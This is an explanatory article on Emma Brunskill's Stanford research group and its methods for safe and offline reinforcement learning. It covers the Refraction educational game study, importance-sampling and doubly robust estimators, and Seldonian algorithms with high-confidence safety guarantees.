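# Emma Brunskill's Stanford group: safe and offline reinforcement learning

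## The group and the problem it works on

Emma Brunskill is a computer scientist at Stanford University. Her research group studies reinforcement learning, which means learning from experience how to choose a series of actions that gives the best total outcome. The group's main applications are teaching and medical treatment. In both fields, trying out a bad rule for choosing actions can hurt people. The group therefore devotes much of its work to what can be learned from records of past decisions and their results. Learning a rule from such records alone is called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning.

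Brunskill finished her doctorate at MIT in 2009, joined Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor in 2011 and moved to Stanford in 2017. Her home page, *Emma Brunskill*, lists her lab as part of the Stanford AI Lab, the university's statistical machine learning group and AI Safety @Stanford. She is also an associate director of the Stanford Causal Science Center, which fits the group's subject because how a patient would have fared under a different treatment is a causal question. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists her as a faculty affiliate for reinforcement learning with safety constraints and "sample efficiency", or learning from few examples. These topics are a small part of the center's work, which also covers self-driving cars, formal verification and large language models.

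The group seldom works alone, and Brunskill's list of her papers, *Publications*, includes many co-authors at other universities. Several of the results on offline learning date from her years at Carnegie Mellon. The list also includes newer projects with language models, such as a 2026 field study of AI-written exams.

The problem differs from most reinforcement learning in three ways. A program that learns backgammon can play millions of games against itself. Brunskill's research statement, *Emma Brunskill*, contrasts such settings with treating advanced liver cancer or training computer technicians, which "both lack good simulators and are inherently data limited". The third difference is that mistakes can do more harm, since a poor treatment rule can hurt a patient while a poor move in backgammon only loses a game.

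### A tutor that can give hints

Suppose a program teaches fractions. Each time a student gets a problem wrong, the program either gives a hint or lets the student try again alone. The information the program has recorded at that moment (which problem, how many errors so far) is the state, *s*. The program's choice is the action, *a*. The program then receives a reward, *r*, a number that scores the outcome, say 1 if the student solves the problem and 0 if not.

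A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. "Give a hint after the second error" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. The usual notation is π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s* under policy π. A trajectory is the record of one student in order: state, action, reward, next state, and so on to the end of the session, at step *L*. The value of a policy is the average total reward that it would earn if the program used it. Brunskill (2020), in *Lecture 14*, slides for her Stanford course on reinforcement learning, writes it as

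V^π = E[ Σ γ^t R_t | π ], summing over steps t = 1 to L.

Here E is the average over students, R_t is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, and all rewards count equally when γ = 1.

Any offline problem involves two policies. The behavior policy, π_b, was in use when the records were made. The target policy, π_e, is a new one whose value someone wants to know before it is used. Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of that value from the old records.

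A hypothetical example shows how data collected under one policy can be used to estimate the value of another. Suppose a tutor's behavior policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to give each of 1,000 students a hint. Of the 500 who get a hint, 300 solve the problem; of the 500 who do not, 200 solve it. The coin-toss policy has an estimated value of 0.5, the share of all students who solved the problem. The policy "always give a hint" has an estimated value of 0.6, the share who solved it among those given a hint. The tutor has never run this second policy, but its value can be estimated because the coin toss made the two groups alike apart from chance.

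If each student faces six such decisions, only about one in 64 will have received a hint every time, which leaves about 16 of the 1,000 whose whole session matches the target policy. The estimate quickly becomes unreliable as the number of decisions grows. Importance weights correct for the mismatch by counting each recorded sequence according to how much more likely it is under the target policy than under the behavior policy, but they cannot supply missing data. If the old tutor never gave hints on some kind of problem, its records hold no evidence about hints there. Evaluating the target policy therefore requires enough overlap, which is the extent to which the records contain the actions that policy would take.

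### The Refraction study

Refraction is a puzzle game about fractions from the Center for Game Science at the University of Washington. Players split laser beams so that each spaceship on the board receives the right amount of power. More than 500,000 people had played it by 2014, but many of those who found it online soon gave up. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, published that year, describes a search for an order of material that would keep more of them playing. Travis Mandel, Yun-En Liu and Zoran Popović of Washington wrote it with Sergey Levine of Stanford and Brunskill, who was then at Carnegie Mellon, so the study predates her Stanford group.

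After two introductory levels, the game offers seven concepts, each taught in a set of two to four levels. The designers' order, which they had playtested heavily, runs from spatial reasoning through halves, fourths, thirds, ninths and sixths to puzzles whose laser does not start at one. In the experiment, the software chose six of the seven concepts, one at a time, and a test level followed. No concept could repeat, and tutorials had to come before the advanced levels that depend on them. These constraints allow 560 fixed orders, plus an unlimited number of policies that adapt to the player.

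The reward was 1 for each concept a player completed after the first, and 0 otherwise. The last concept counted only if the player also finished the test level. The team ignored the first concept because many players quit early for reasons unrelated to the order of the concepts, such as disliking puzzle games.

The records came from BrainPOP, an educational website for schoolchildren. For about six weeks the game chose at random among the permitted concepts, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. A random behavior policy is close to ideal for off-policy evaluation because every permitted order could occur and the probabilities are known exactly, neither of which is usually true of medical records.

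The hard part was deciding which information a policy should use. The game logged 4,500 measurements per decision, many of them probably irrelevant. Mandel and colleagues compared about two dozen candidates, including the designers' order, the best fixed orders found by exhaustive search, and adaptive policies. In the candidate that performed best, a small neural network learned to predict how long a player would continue, and a standard compression method reduced the network's 100 internal signals to two. A model with ten hidden player states then used those two numbers to plan the next concept.

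The team scored the candidate policies by dividing the records into five consecutive periods and testing each policy on a period not used to train it. They did this because the players change over time. During a school holiday, for instance, a different set of children plays from home. A policy that suits only one period should score badly on the others. They subtracted from each score the value of choosing at random over the same period.

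A better model of the players did not always yield a better policy. Going from ten hidden states to fifteen or twenty improved the model's fit to held-out data but lowered the policy's estimated reward. The larger models captured details of play that made no difference to which concept should come next. If the team had picked its model by predictive fit, as is common, it would have picked a worse policy. In the same comparison, the designers' order had a lower estimated reward than random choice.

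The estimates were noisy, so the team tested four policies in the game at the same time, each on 500 new players: random choice, the designers' order, the best adaptive policy, and a fixed order extracted from the adaptive one. The adaptive policy earned on average 32% more reward than random choice or the designers' order. The gain was 0.38 of a concept, or roughly one level, which implies an average of about 1.6 concepts after the first instead of 1.2. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 against random choice, p < 0.0001 against the designers' order).

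All four averages fell inside the 95% intervals that the team had computed offline, which is reassuring, though the width of the intervals made this more likely. It is less clear how much the adaptation contributed. The extracted fixed order did not differ significantly from random choice (p = 0.112), but the paper reports no test comparing it directly with the adaptive policy. The adaptive policy mostly chose between two sequences based on how a player did in the introduction. It seems to have moved players who did well on to halves, and those who did poorly on to spatial reasoning, which involves no mathematics.

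Brunskill's research statement describes the result as a 30% increase in "engagement", while the paper's abstract calls the reward "achievement-based" and gives 32%, which the paper's conclusion rounds to 30%. "Engagement" is the safer description, because the reward counts completed concepts and nobody tested what the players knew about fractions afterwards. Mandel and colleagues say that a test on exit is impractical in a game that children can leave at any moment. They argue that finishing a set of levels takes some mastery of the concept, but concede that players can get through most levels by trial and error. The study therefore gives good evidence that children got further in the game, but only indirect evidence that they learned more.

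### What "safe" means

In ordinary speech a safe tutor or a safe treatment is one that does no harm. The technical sense in this literature is narrower. Brunskill's lecture slides call an offline learning algorithm safe if

Pr( V^A(D) ≥ V^π_b ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*D* is the set of records, *A* is the algorithm, and *A(D)* is the policy the algorithm returns from those records. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm will not replace the current policy with a worse one. The user picks δ. At δ = 0.05, someone who collected a hundred new sets of records the same way and ran the algorithm on each would expect it to return a worse policy at most five times.

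The definition comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which was written at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe Research, not in Brunskill's group. The slides credit Philip Thomas, who has since written many papers with Brunskill. In the 2015 version, the user may set any minimum performance, and the current policy's value is one natural choice. If no candidate meets the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays. An algorithm that always returned that result would be safe but useless, so a method also has to be judged by how often it finds an improvement. Thomas and colleagues report that their method, which provides this guarantee, tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Refraction team had no such guarantee. They chose the policy with the highest estimated performance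 and relied on the field test to catch a mistake.

The guarantee concerns average performance, so a new policy can meet it while serving some students worse than the old one did. It also assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues state that if the population or its responses shift, the stated probability is only approximate.

The largest gap is the reward, because the guarantee applies to whatever reward the user supplies. The Refraction reward counts concepts without regard to which ones they are, and the best fixed order in that study left out fourths. A policy could earn more of this reward by putting off the mathematics for children who struggle with it, and it would still pass a safety test based on the same reward. A tutor simulation presented at the 2026 conference of the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) had a related problem. The learned policy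 cut the steps a simulated student needed to reach mastery from about 37 to 25, but according to the analysis, this came from how the reward was built and not from meaningful teaching. The policy chose quizzes for 36 to 39% of its actions, modestly more than the third they would get in an even split between teaching, quizzing and reviewing.

One partial remedy is to let users state separately what must not happen. Thomas, Brunskill and four co-authors proposed this in *Science* in 2019, with an insulin pump as an example. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *AI Safety* page, a medical researcher marks past blood sugar traces that dipped dangerously low, and the algorithm guarantees, with high probability, that it will not change the pump's settings in a way that makes such dips more frequent. The researcher does not need to know which settings cause them. Stanford News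 (2019) reported that the group had tried this only in a blood glucose simulator and was not ready to test it on people. The guarantee covers only harms that someone has recognized and marked.

Someone using this work would therefore first estimate the value of the candidate policies from the records and choose one that is unlikely to do worse than present practice. Teachers or clinicians would then review what the policy does, since they may spot a bad reward that calculations using that reward can't reveal. A test on people comes only after that review, with the present policy running alongside for comparison.

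## Estimating how a new policy would perform from old records

Real behavior policies rarely choose actions with equal probability, and most sessions involve more than one decision. Importance weights extend the reasoning of the coin-toss example to these cases.

### Importance weights

The importance weight of a trajectory up to step *t* is a product with one ratio for each decision:

ρ_t = [π_e(a_1 | s_1) / π_b(a_1 | s_1)] × … × [π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)].

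The chance of moving from one situation to the next is the same under both policies, so it cancels out. The method therefore works without a model of how students learn or how patients respond.

Write *G* for the total reward in a record and ρ for the weight of the whole record. With *n* records, ordinary importance sampling averages the weighted rewards, while weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights:

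Ordinary: V̂ = Σ ρ_i G_i / n

Weighted: V̂ = Σ ρ_i G_i / Σ ρ_i

Suppose the old tutor gives a hint with probability 0.2 and the new one always does. A student who got a hint has weight 1/0.2 = 5, and a student who did not has weight 0. Of 100 students, 25 got a hint, and 17 of those solved the problem. The ordinary estimate is 17 × 5 / 100 = 0.85. The weighted estimate is 17 × 5 / (25 × 5) = 0.68, which is the success rate among the students who got hints.

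The two estimates differ because the tutor would give 20 hints on average but happened to give 25. Ordinary importance sampling divides by 100 regardless, so the extra hints push its estimate up. If all 25 students had succeeded, it would have returned 1.25, an impossible success rate. It is unbiased, though, meaning that its average over many sets of records equals the true value. The weighted form is biased when there are few records. If only one record has nonzero weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is that student's reward. The bias shrinks as records accumulate. Researchers usually compare estimators by mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the squared bias, so a little bias is often worth accepting for a large cut in variance.

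Now suppose each session has ten such decisions. A record with ten hints has weight 5^10, about 9.8 million, and occurs about once in 9.8 million sessions. With 10,000 students there will almost certainly be no such record, so the ordinary estimate will be 0 and the weighted one will be undefined (0/0). If there were one, and that student earned a reward of 1, the ordinary estimate would be about 977. A variant called per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with early rewards but not with a test at the end of the session.

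Formally, overlap requires the behavior policy to give a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take. This tutor meets the condition, since 0.2 is more than zero. Overlap guarantees a good estimate with unlimited records, but an estimate from 10,000 could still be very inaccurate.

### Adding a model

Another approach is to fit a model of how actions lead to new situations and rewards, then simulate the target policy in that model. If a student got a hint on the third problem, that record helps estimate the effect of hints on that problem, even if the rest of the session looks nothing like what the target policy would do. Model-based estimates don't use importance weights, so they vary much less from one set of records to another. But if the model leaves out something that matters, adding more records will not correct the resulting error.

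The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's answer and uses weighted records to correct it. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li introduced the version for sequences of decisions in 2015. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, both then at Carnegie Mellon, rewrote it in a form that makes the correction visible. With γ = 1 it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i v̂(s_1) + Σ_i Σ_t w_t [ r_t + v̂(s_{t+1}) − q̂(s_t, a_t) ], where w_t = ρ_t / n.

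The states, actions, rewards and weights are those of record *i*. v̂(s) is the model's prediction of the total reward from state *s* onward under the target policy, and q̂(s, a) is the same prediction if the first action is *a*. The term in brackets is the model's error at that step.

In the one-decision example, suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.7 with a hint. That would mean 17.5 successes among the 25 students who got hints, but there were 17, so the estimate is 0.7 − 5 × 0.5/100 = 0.675. A worse model that predicts 0.5 gives 0.725, and one that predicts 0 gives the ordinary estimate of 0.85. The method is called "doubly robust" because its estimate does well if the model is accurate, and stays unbiased with a bad model as long as the behavior policy's probabilities are known.

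Thomas and Brunskill's first new estimator, weighted doubly robust, divides each record's weight by the sum of all records' weights at that step instead of by *n*. In the hint example it returns 0.68 whichever of the three predictions the model makes. In their simulations it had a lower mean squared error than every other estimator that used importance weights, sometimes by a factor of more than ten.

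The weighted doubly robust estimate was less accurate than the plain model-based estimate in ModelWin, a test problem where the model quickly becomes correct. Even a perfect model can't predict individual outcomes that depend on chance, and large weights multiply those prediction errors. In ModelFail, where the model can't represent the problem, the model-based error stopped falling while the weighted doubly robust error kept shrinking.

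The second estimator, MAGIC, avoids having to choose. It computes a series of estimates g_j, each of which uses importance weights for the steps up to *j* and the model for the rest. At one end of the series is the pure model and at the other is weighted doubly robust. MAGIC returns the average Σ x_j g_j, with nonnegative weights *x* that sum to 1 and minimize

xᵀ ( Ω̂ + b̂ b̂ᵀ ) x.

Here Ω̂ holds the estimated variances and covariances of the g_j, and b̂ their estimated biases, so the expression estimates mean squared error. The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the new policy's true value, which is unknown. Thomas and Brunskill estimate it as the distance from each g_j to a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With few records, the interval is wide and most of the g_j fall inside it, so their estimated bias is zero and MAGIC puts more weight on those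 that vary least. As records accumulate, the interval narrows and a wrong model has less influence.

MAGIC roughly matched the better of the two methods in ModelFail and ModelWin. It beat both in a third problem, Hybrid, where the model lacks information only early on, as a tutoring program does before it has data on a student's ability. A restricted version that could mix only the two extremes did relatively poorly in Hybrid, so the gain came from switching to the model partway through a trajectory.

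These were small problems, and Thomas and Brunskill built some of them to expose particular weaknesses. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) reports a broader test of 33 estimators in eight simulated environments. No estimator was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best result most often, in 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q evaluation, which learns q̂ directly by repeated regression, did so in 23.7% when used alone.

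In the same benchmark, differences between the policies reduced accuracy more than long sessions did, though long sessions are the usual worry. Compared with a baseline of short sessions and similar policies, estimates were about ten times less accurate when the sessions were longer. They were about a hundred times less accurate when the policies instead differed more, by an amount chosen to have the same effect on the largest possible weight.

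Someone with only one set of hospital records doesn't know the new policy's true performance, so they can't check which estimator to trust. *OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), from Brunskill's group, therefore combines whatever estimators the user supplies into a weighted sum, Σ α_i V̂_i, where V̂_i is the estimate from estimator i. The weights α_i sum to 1 and minimize αᵀ Â α, where each entry of Â estimates the average product of two estimators' errors. OPERA computes these entries by drawing many smaller samples from the records, rerunning every estimator on each sample, and measuring how much the results differ from those on the full records.

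With ideal α_i, the combination would have a mean squared error no higher than that of any estimator in it. In practice the α_i are estimated, so this isn't guaranteed. OPERA could also give all the weight to an estimator that returned the same wrong number on every sample, because that estimator would appear to have no error. Nie and colleagues therefore require at least one estimator to approach the true value as records accumulate in order to show that the combination does too.

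### Synthetic records

A hospital deciding whether to try a new treatment rule also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. When the treatments in the records overlap little with those the new rule would choose, a valid confidence interval can be too wide to help. One possible remedy is to train a generative model on the records and use it to produce as many synthetic patients as needed, all treated under the new rule. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, a mostly Stanford group that includes Brunskill, studied in *PERRY* (2025) how to do this without letting the generative model's errors distort the results.

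Their main method, DR-PPI, splits the real records into two halves and trains a generative model on the first. The model produces N synthetic trajectories under the target policy, whose average total reward is a first estimate. For each real record in the second half, the model also produces M synthetic trajectories from the same starting state. The method then compares the real record's weighted reward with the average synthetic one:

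V̂ = (1/N) Σ G̃ + (2/n) Σ_j [ ρ_j G_j − (1/M) Σ_m G̃_{j,m} ].

*G* is a real total reward and G̃ is a synthetic one. If the generative model overestimates the total reward by 0.1 on average, the first term is 0.1 too high and the second is 0.1 too low, so the error cancels. The method then swaps the halves, averages the two results and computes a confidence interval from the variance of both terms.

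Mandyam and colleagues tested the method on four problems:

- **Inventory:** a simulated shop that orders stock for 20 days under random demand.
- **Sepsis:** a simulator with eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) and mechanical ventilation.
- **HalfCheetah:** a simulated two-dimensional robot that learns to run.
- **MIMIC-IV:** records of patients at a Boston hospital who received potassium through a drip. The behavior policy was that of patients on lower doses and the target policy that of patients on higher doses. The reward depended on whether potassium was in the normal range within two hours.

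The table gives the widths of the 95% intervals. "Pooled" means importance sampling that simply added the synthetic records to the real ones.

| Test | True value | Ordinary importance sampling | Pooled | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.51 | 1,929.70 | 54.66 (missed) | 1,918.38 |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,975.75 | 281.88 | 151.93 (missed) | 281.81 |
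| MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Pooling gave narrow intervals that missed the true value in all four tests. On the inventory problem, the interval ran from about −808 to −754. Pooling treats each synthetic record as new evidence, so the interval shrinks around the generative model's estimate even if that estimate is wrong.

Over repeated runs, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96% of the time in the three simulators and 98% of the time on the hospital records. These figures are rough because each test had only 25 or 50 runs, but they are consistent with the intended 95%.

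The gain in precision was much less impressive. DR-PPI narrowed the interval by about a quarter on sepsis, by less than 1% on inventory, and hardly at all on the other two. Judging from the formula, the gains were small because the correction still contains importance weights, and the synthetic average it subtracts depends only on the starting state, so it can't remove the variation that the weights create later in a trajectory. On the hospital records, the interval ran from 0.29 to 1.48, or from about 0.4 to 2 times the true value. It contains the true value but is too wide to settle which potassium rule is better. A version of ordinary importance sampling that gets its interval by resampling the records gave a slightly narrower interval there, with a width of 1.09 compared with about 1.19 for DR-PPI.

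Mandyam and colleagues recommend computing both intervals and using the narrower one, but choosing an interval after seeing its width can lower the chance that it contains the true value. They leave a rigorous rule for choosing between them to later work. Their second method, CP-Gen, estimates the value for patients who start in one particular state. Its intervals on the hospital records were far narrower, though they contained the true value slightly less often than intended in three of the four tests.

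All these methods rely on the behavior policy's probabilities, which analysts of medical records usually have to estimate. In the inventory problem, the behavior policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 1/11, or about 0.091. The team deliberately raised the assumed probability of five actions and lowered that of five others. DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% with no error to 90% with an error of 0.01, and to 72% with an error of 0.03. Over 20 decisions, an error of 0.01 can change a weight by a factor of eight.

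### What the records leave out

Even with perfect estimates of how often doctors chose each treatment, an evaluation can be wrong if there is an unmeasured confounder, something missing from the records that influenced both the action and the outcome. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and their Stanford colleagues give the example of sepsis patients with undiagnosed heart failure. Heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also makes the case more dangerous. Late antibiotics would then look worse in the records than they are. Neither importance weights nor a model can correct for this, because both use only recorded data.

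Without some limit on the confounder's influence, the records are compatible with almost any answer. The paper therefore assumes that if two patients have identical records but differ in something unrecorded, their odds of getting one treatment instead of another differ by a factor of at most Γ. At Γ = 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. At Γ = 2, a doctor who gives antibiotics to half of one group of patients might give them to as many as two thirds of another group with the same records but a different unrecorded trait.

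If confounding affects every decision, even a modest Γ can badly bias the estimate. The paper gives a toy example in which a hidden coin toss decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. A toss that leads to a good outcome also makes one action slightly more likely at each decision. With Γ = 2 and ten decisions, records that contain that action every time are 32 times as likely to have a good outcome as a bad one. Even with unlimited records, importance sampling would estimate a 97% success rate for always taking that action, when the true rate is 50%.

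Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that confounding affects only one decision, at a known time. For sepsis, they choose the decision about antibiotics when the patient arrives, and assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often affect the first decision. The assumption about later decisions is harder to defend, because experienced staff also react to how a patient looks. The bounds do not hold if this assumption is false.

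Under this assumption, a simple lower bound on the value divides every positive outcome by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. This bound is too pessimistic because it assumes the confounder exaggerated every good outcome at once. The tighter method requires the adjustments to average 1, so making some outcomes less likely makes others more likely. It fits a regression for each possible action at the confounded step, weighting outcomes below the prediction Γ times as much as those above it.

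The team tried both bounds in the sepsis simulator, on two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. They generated the records with Γ = 5. With the tighter bounds, they could show that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 for the simple bounds. Someone still has to judge what Γ is plausible, because it can't be determined from the records. The overlap problem also remains, and the team found that it made estimation difficult beyond about ten steps. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops bounds for processes with no fixed end and demonstrates them on a simulated grid.

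### Estimation in 2026

Recent papers have made progress on long sessions, intervals and missing actions, but most of them assume that the records contain everything that influenced the choice of action.

The weight of 5^10 in the tutor example comes from multiplying ratios over the whole session. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) learns a separate weight for each recorded decision, one step at a time. (Jiang co-invented the doubly robust estimate for sequences.) The weights at each step must make the recorded actions resemble the target policy's actions, as measured by a chosen set of candidate value functions. If the tutor's problems come in a fixed order and the effect of a hint does not depend on earlier hints, the weights stay near 5 at every step. If earlier hints do matter, the state has to include them and the weights grow again.

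Li and Jiang prove an error bound that grows with the size of the weights but not with the complexity of the set of functions. The set must contain the target policy's true value function, a weaker condition than earlier general analyses needed. This assumption is still hard to check with real records.

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute confidence intervals for these estimates. The method fits a model to the records, generates many artificial data sets from it under the behavior policy, and measures how much the estimate varies among them. In one small simulated problem with 100 records, its 95% interval was 11% narrower than one from resampling whole records, with about the same coverage. In a second problem, a walk along a cliff edge where the new policy and the behavior policy overlapped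 poorly, the 95% interval contained the true value only 72% of the time with 50 records, and it took 500 records to reach 95%. The method is therefore least reliable when records are scarce, which is when a hospital or school would most want a narrower interval.

A more direct response to poor overlap is to ask someone what would have happened under an action that wasn't taken. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which of these judgments to buy when experts are expensive and language models are cheap but less reliable. The method uses the judgments only in the model part of a doubly robust estimate, so biased judgments make the estimate noisier without shifting its average. Enough bad judgments can still make the estimate worse than it would be without any.

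The team tested this on a problem built from 6.1 million student interactions with ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, using three inexpensive language models as judges. The best allocation reduced the mean squared error by 10.77%, compared with 20.58% in a synthetic clinical problem. When the team estimated each judge's reliability from a small pilot, the reductions were 8.47% and 19.13%, respectively. The method handles only single decisions so far, and it still needs the old policy to have sometimes taken each of the new policy's actions.

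## Choosing a new policy without doing worse than the current one

The simplest way to choose among candidate policies is to take the one with the highest estimated value, as the Refraction team did before its field test. This can pick the wrong policy even when the estimator is unbiased, because a school or hospital has to choose using only one set of records.

### Why the highest estimate can be the wrong choice

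Suppose a tutor makes ten decisions per student, each between two actions, and the old policy chooses between them with equal probability. The reward is 1 for a student who gets the first action all ten times and 0.5 for everyone else. The old policy's expected reward is almost exactly 0.5, and that of a new policy that always takes the first action is 1.

Each record has a 1/1,024 chance of matching the new policy, so there is a 91% chance that none of 100 records matches. Ordinary importance sampling then estimates the new policy's value as 0, and the old policy wins the comparison. In most of the remaining cases, one record matches and the estimate is 10.24. These estimates average to the correct value of 1, but the new policy still loses 91% of the time even though it is better. It would need 710 records to win at least half the time.

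The example follows one in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, a 2017 paper from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill. They call a selection method unfair if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one, which is unrelated to fairness between groups of people. They calculate that with 50 decisions instead of ten, importance sampling would need more than 10^14 records to be fair.

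Importance sampling can rank the worse of two policies higher more often than not. In one simulation, a program can move right along a chain of ten states for no reward, or return to the start for a reward of 1. Moving right at the end of the chain gives a reward of 10 each time. Over 200 steps, a policy that nearly always moves right collects several times as much reward as one that nearly always goes back. With 1,000 records in which coin tosses chose the moves, ordinary importance sampling ranked the worse policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. Coin tosses rarely produce the long run of moves that leads to the large reward, so the estimates favor policies that collect rewards early.

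Importance sampling also favors policies that do well in short sessions. Doroudi and colleagues simulated sessions of either two or 80 steps, with one policy suited to each length. The short-session policy's true value was about 1.4 and the long-session policy's was about 39.5, but their median estimates were 0.98 and 0.01. Each extra decision multiplies a session's weight by another ratio, usually below 1, so long sessions contribute almost nothing to the estimate. In a tutoring program, this could favor a policy that makes students quit.

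Estimating the value separately for each session length and then combining the results largely fixed the problem in that simulation. The method worked less well when the policies affected session length. In that case, it still usually picked the worse policy when that policy's value was about a fifth lower than the better one's.

Another remedy is to decline to choose. Doroudi and colleagues prove that the comparison is fair if

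w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ ε √(2n / ln 2).

Here w₁ and w₂ are the largest weights possible under each policy, V₁ and V₂ are the largest possible total rewards, *n* is the number of records, and ε is the difference between the policies' values. If the condition fails, the algorithm returns "No Fair Comparison". The condition is very conservative. In the ten-decision example, it requires about 1.5 million records, although 710 are enough. The user also has to guess ε, since the true difference is unknown.

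### The safe improvement test

A school with a working tutor doesn't need to rank every candidate. It needs evidence that one new policy is at least as good as the present one. The test that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015 has four steps:

1. Split the records into a small part for searching and a larger part for testing (a fifth and four fifths in their experiments).
2. Use the small part to find a single candidate policy.
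3. Use the larger part to compute a lower confidence bound, a number that the candidate's true value exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the current policy's value. Otherwise keep the current policy.

The split matters because a search through many policies tends to find ones that look good in the records by chance. A test on the same records would favor those policies for the same reason. Even with two candidates, each tested at δ = 0.05, the chance of wrongly approving at least one could reach 0.10.

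Take a tutor whose current success rate is 0.60, treated as known, and a single decision per student. Among the students in the test records whose treatment matched the new policy, 68% succeeded. An approximate one-sided 95% bound is

0.68 − 1.645 √(0.68 × 0.32 / n),

where *n* is now the number of matching students. With 25 of them the bound is about 0.53, so the old policy stays. With 400 it is about 0.64, and the school can switch.

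This test may keep the old policy even when the new one is better. If the new policy's true success rate were 0.68, the test would approve it about 27% of the time with 25 matching students, compared with 96% with 400. With small data sets, the method is therefore safe mainly because it usually keeps the old policy.

How much data the test needs depends on the type of bound. Thomas and colleagues compared three:

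- **A concentration inequality** makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is very cautious.
- **Student's t-test** assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true.
- **The bootstrap** resamples the records to estimate how much that average varies.

They computed 95% confidence lower bounds on the mean 100,000 times, using artificial data with a few very large values, as importance weights often produce. The concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The bootstrap did about 5% of the time, as intended, and the t-test did less than 5% of the time until the samples became large.

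In Mountain Car, a standard simulation of an underpowered car climbing out of a valley, the algorithm needed 900 trajectories to improve the policy when it used the concentration inequality. Limiting how far the candidate could depart from the old policy cut this to 400. Without the limit, a search with few trajectories tends to find a policy that looks excellent but then fails the test. The limited policy is απ + (1 − α)π₀, where π₀ is the old policy, π is the new one and α is chosen by cross-validation.

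When the test was repeated as new records came in, the bootstrap allowed improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. The permitted rate of wrong approvals was 5%. The observed rate stayed below 0.6% in Mountain Car for every type of bound, and there were no wrong approvals in the other two problems, a small grid and an advertising simulation built from company data.

### Letting the user define the harm

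The 2015 test protects only the reward. The insulin proposal that appeared in *Science* in 2019, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, extends it to harms that the user defines. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behavior, *g*, which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

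Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *A(D)* is again what algorithm *A* returns from records *D*. For a treatment policy, *g* could be the rate of dangerous episodes under the new policy minus the rate under the old one. With several harms, each gets its own *g* and δ.

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. The user must then choose the size of the penalty, and a learner with limited data may still return a harmful policy because it underestimated the harm. A Seldonian algorithm instead uses separate records to test whether a candidate policy meets the constraint, as in the safe improvement test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst project page, this can happen when the user's demands contradict each other or when the user wants a very high probability of meeting the constraint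 from very little data.

The experiment on student grades involved prediction rather than a series of decisions. Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their grade point averages over three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with average errors about 0.3 points apart on a four-point scale. The team then required a gap of at most 0.05 points with 95% probability. Both versions of the Seldonian algorithm met this limit and never returned "No Solution Found".

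The team also predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. Two existing methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, though they often returned no solution when they had too few records.

The diabetes experiment did involve learning a policy, which set the insulin dose before a meal. A detailed simulator of human metabolism supplied the outcomes. The comparison method used importance sampling to pick the policy with the highest estimated reward. Although the reward penalized low blood sugar, this method often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm found improvements with one to five months of simulated data and never returned such a policy in 200 trials, though that result is compatible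 with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues present all of these experiments as a proof of principle.

### Where the guarantee can break

The most important assumption is that future cases resemble past ones. In the tutor example, the bound of 0.64 applies to students like the 400 in the records. If next year's students benefit less from hints, the new policy could do worse than the old one. More records from past years would then make the school more confident in a bound that doesn't apply to its new students.

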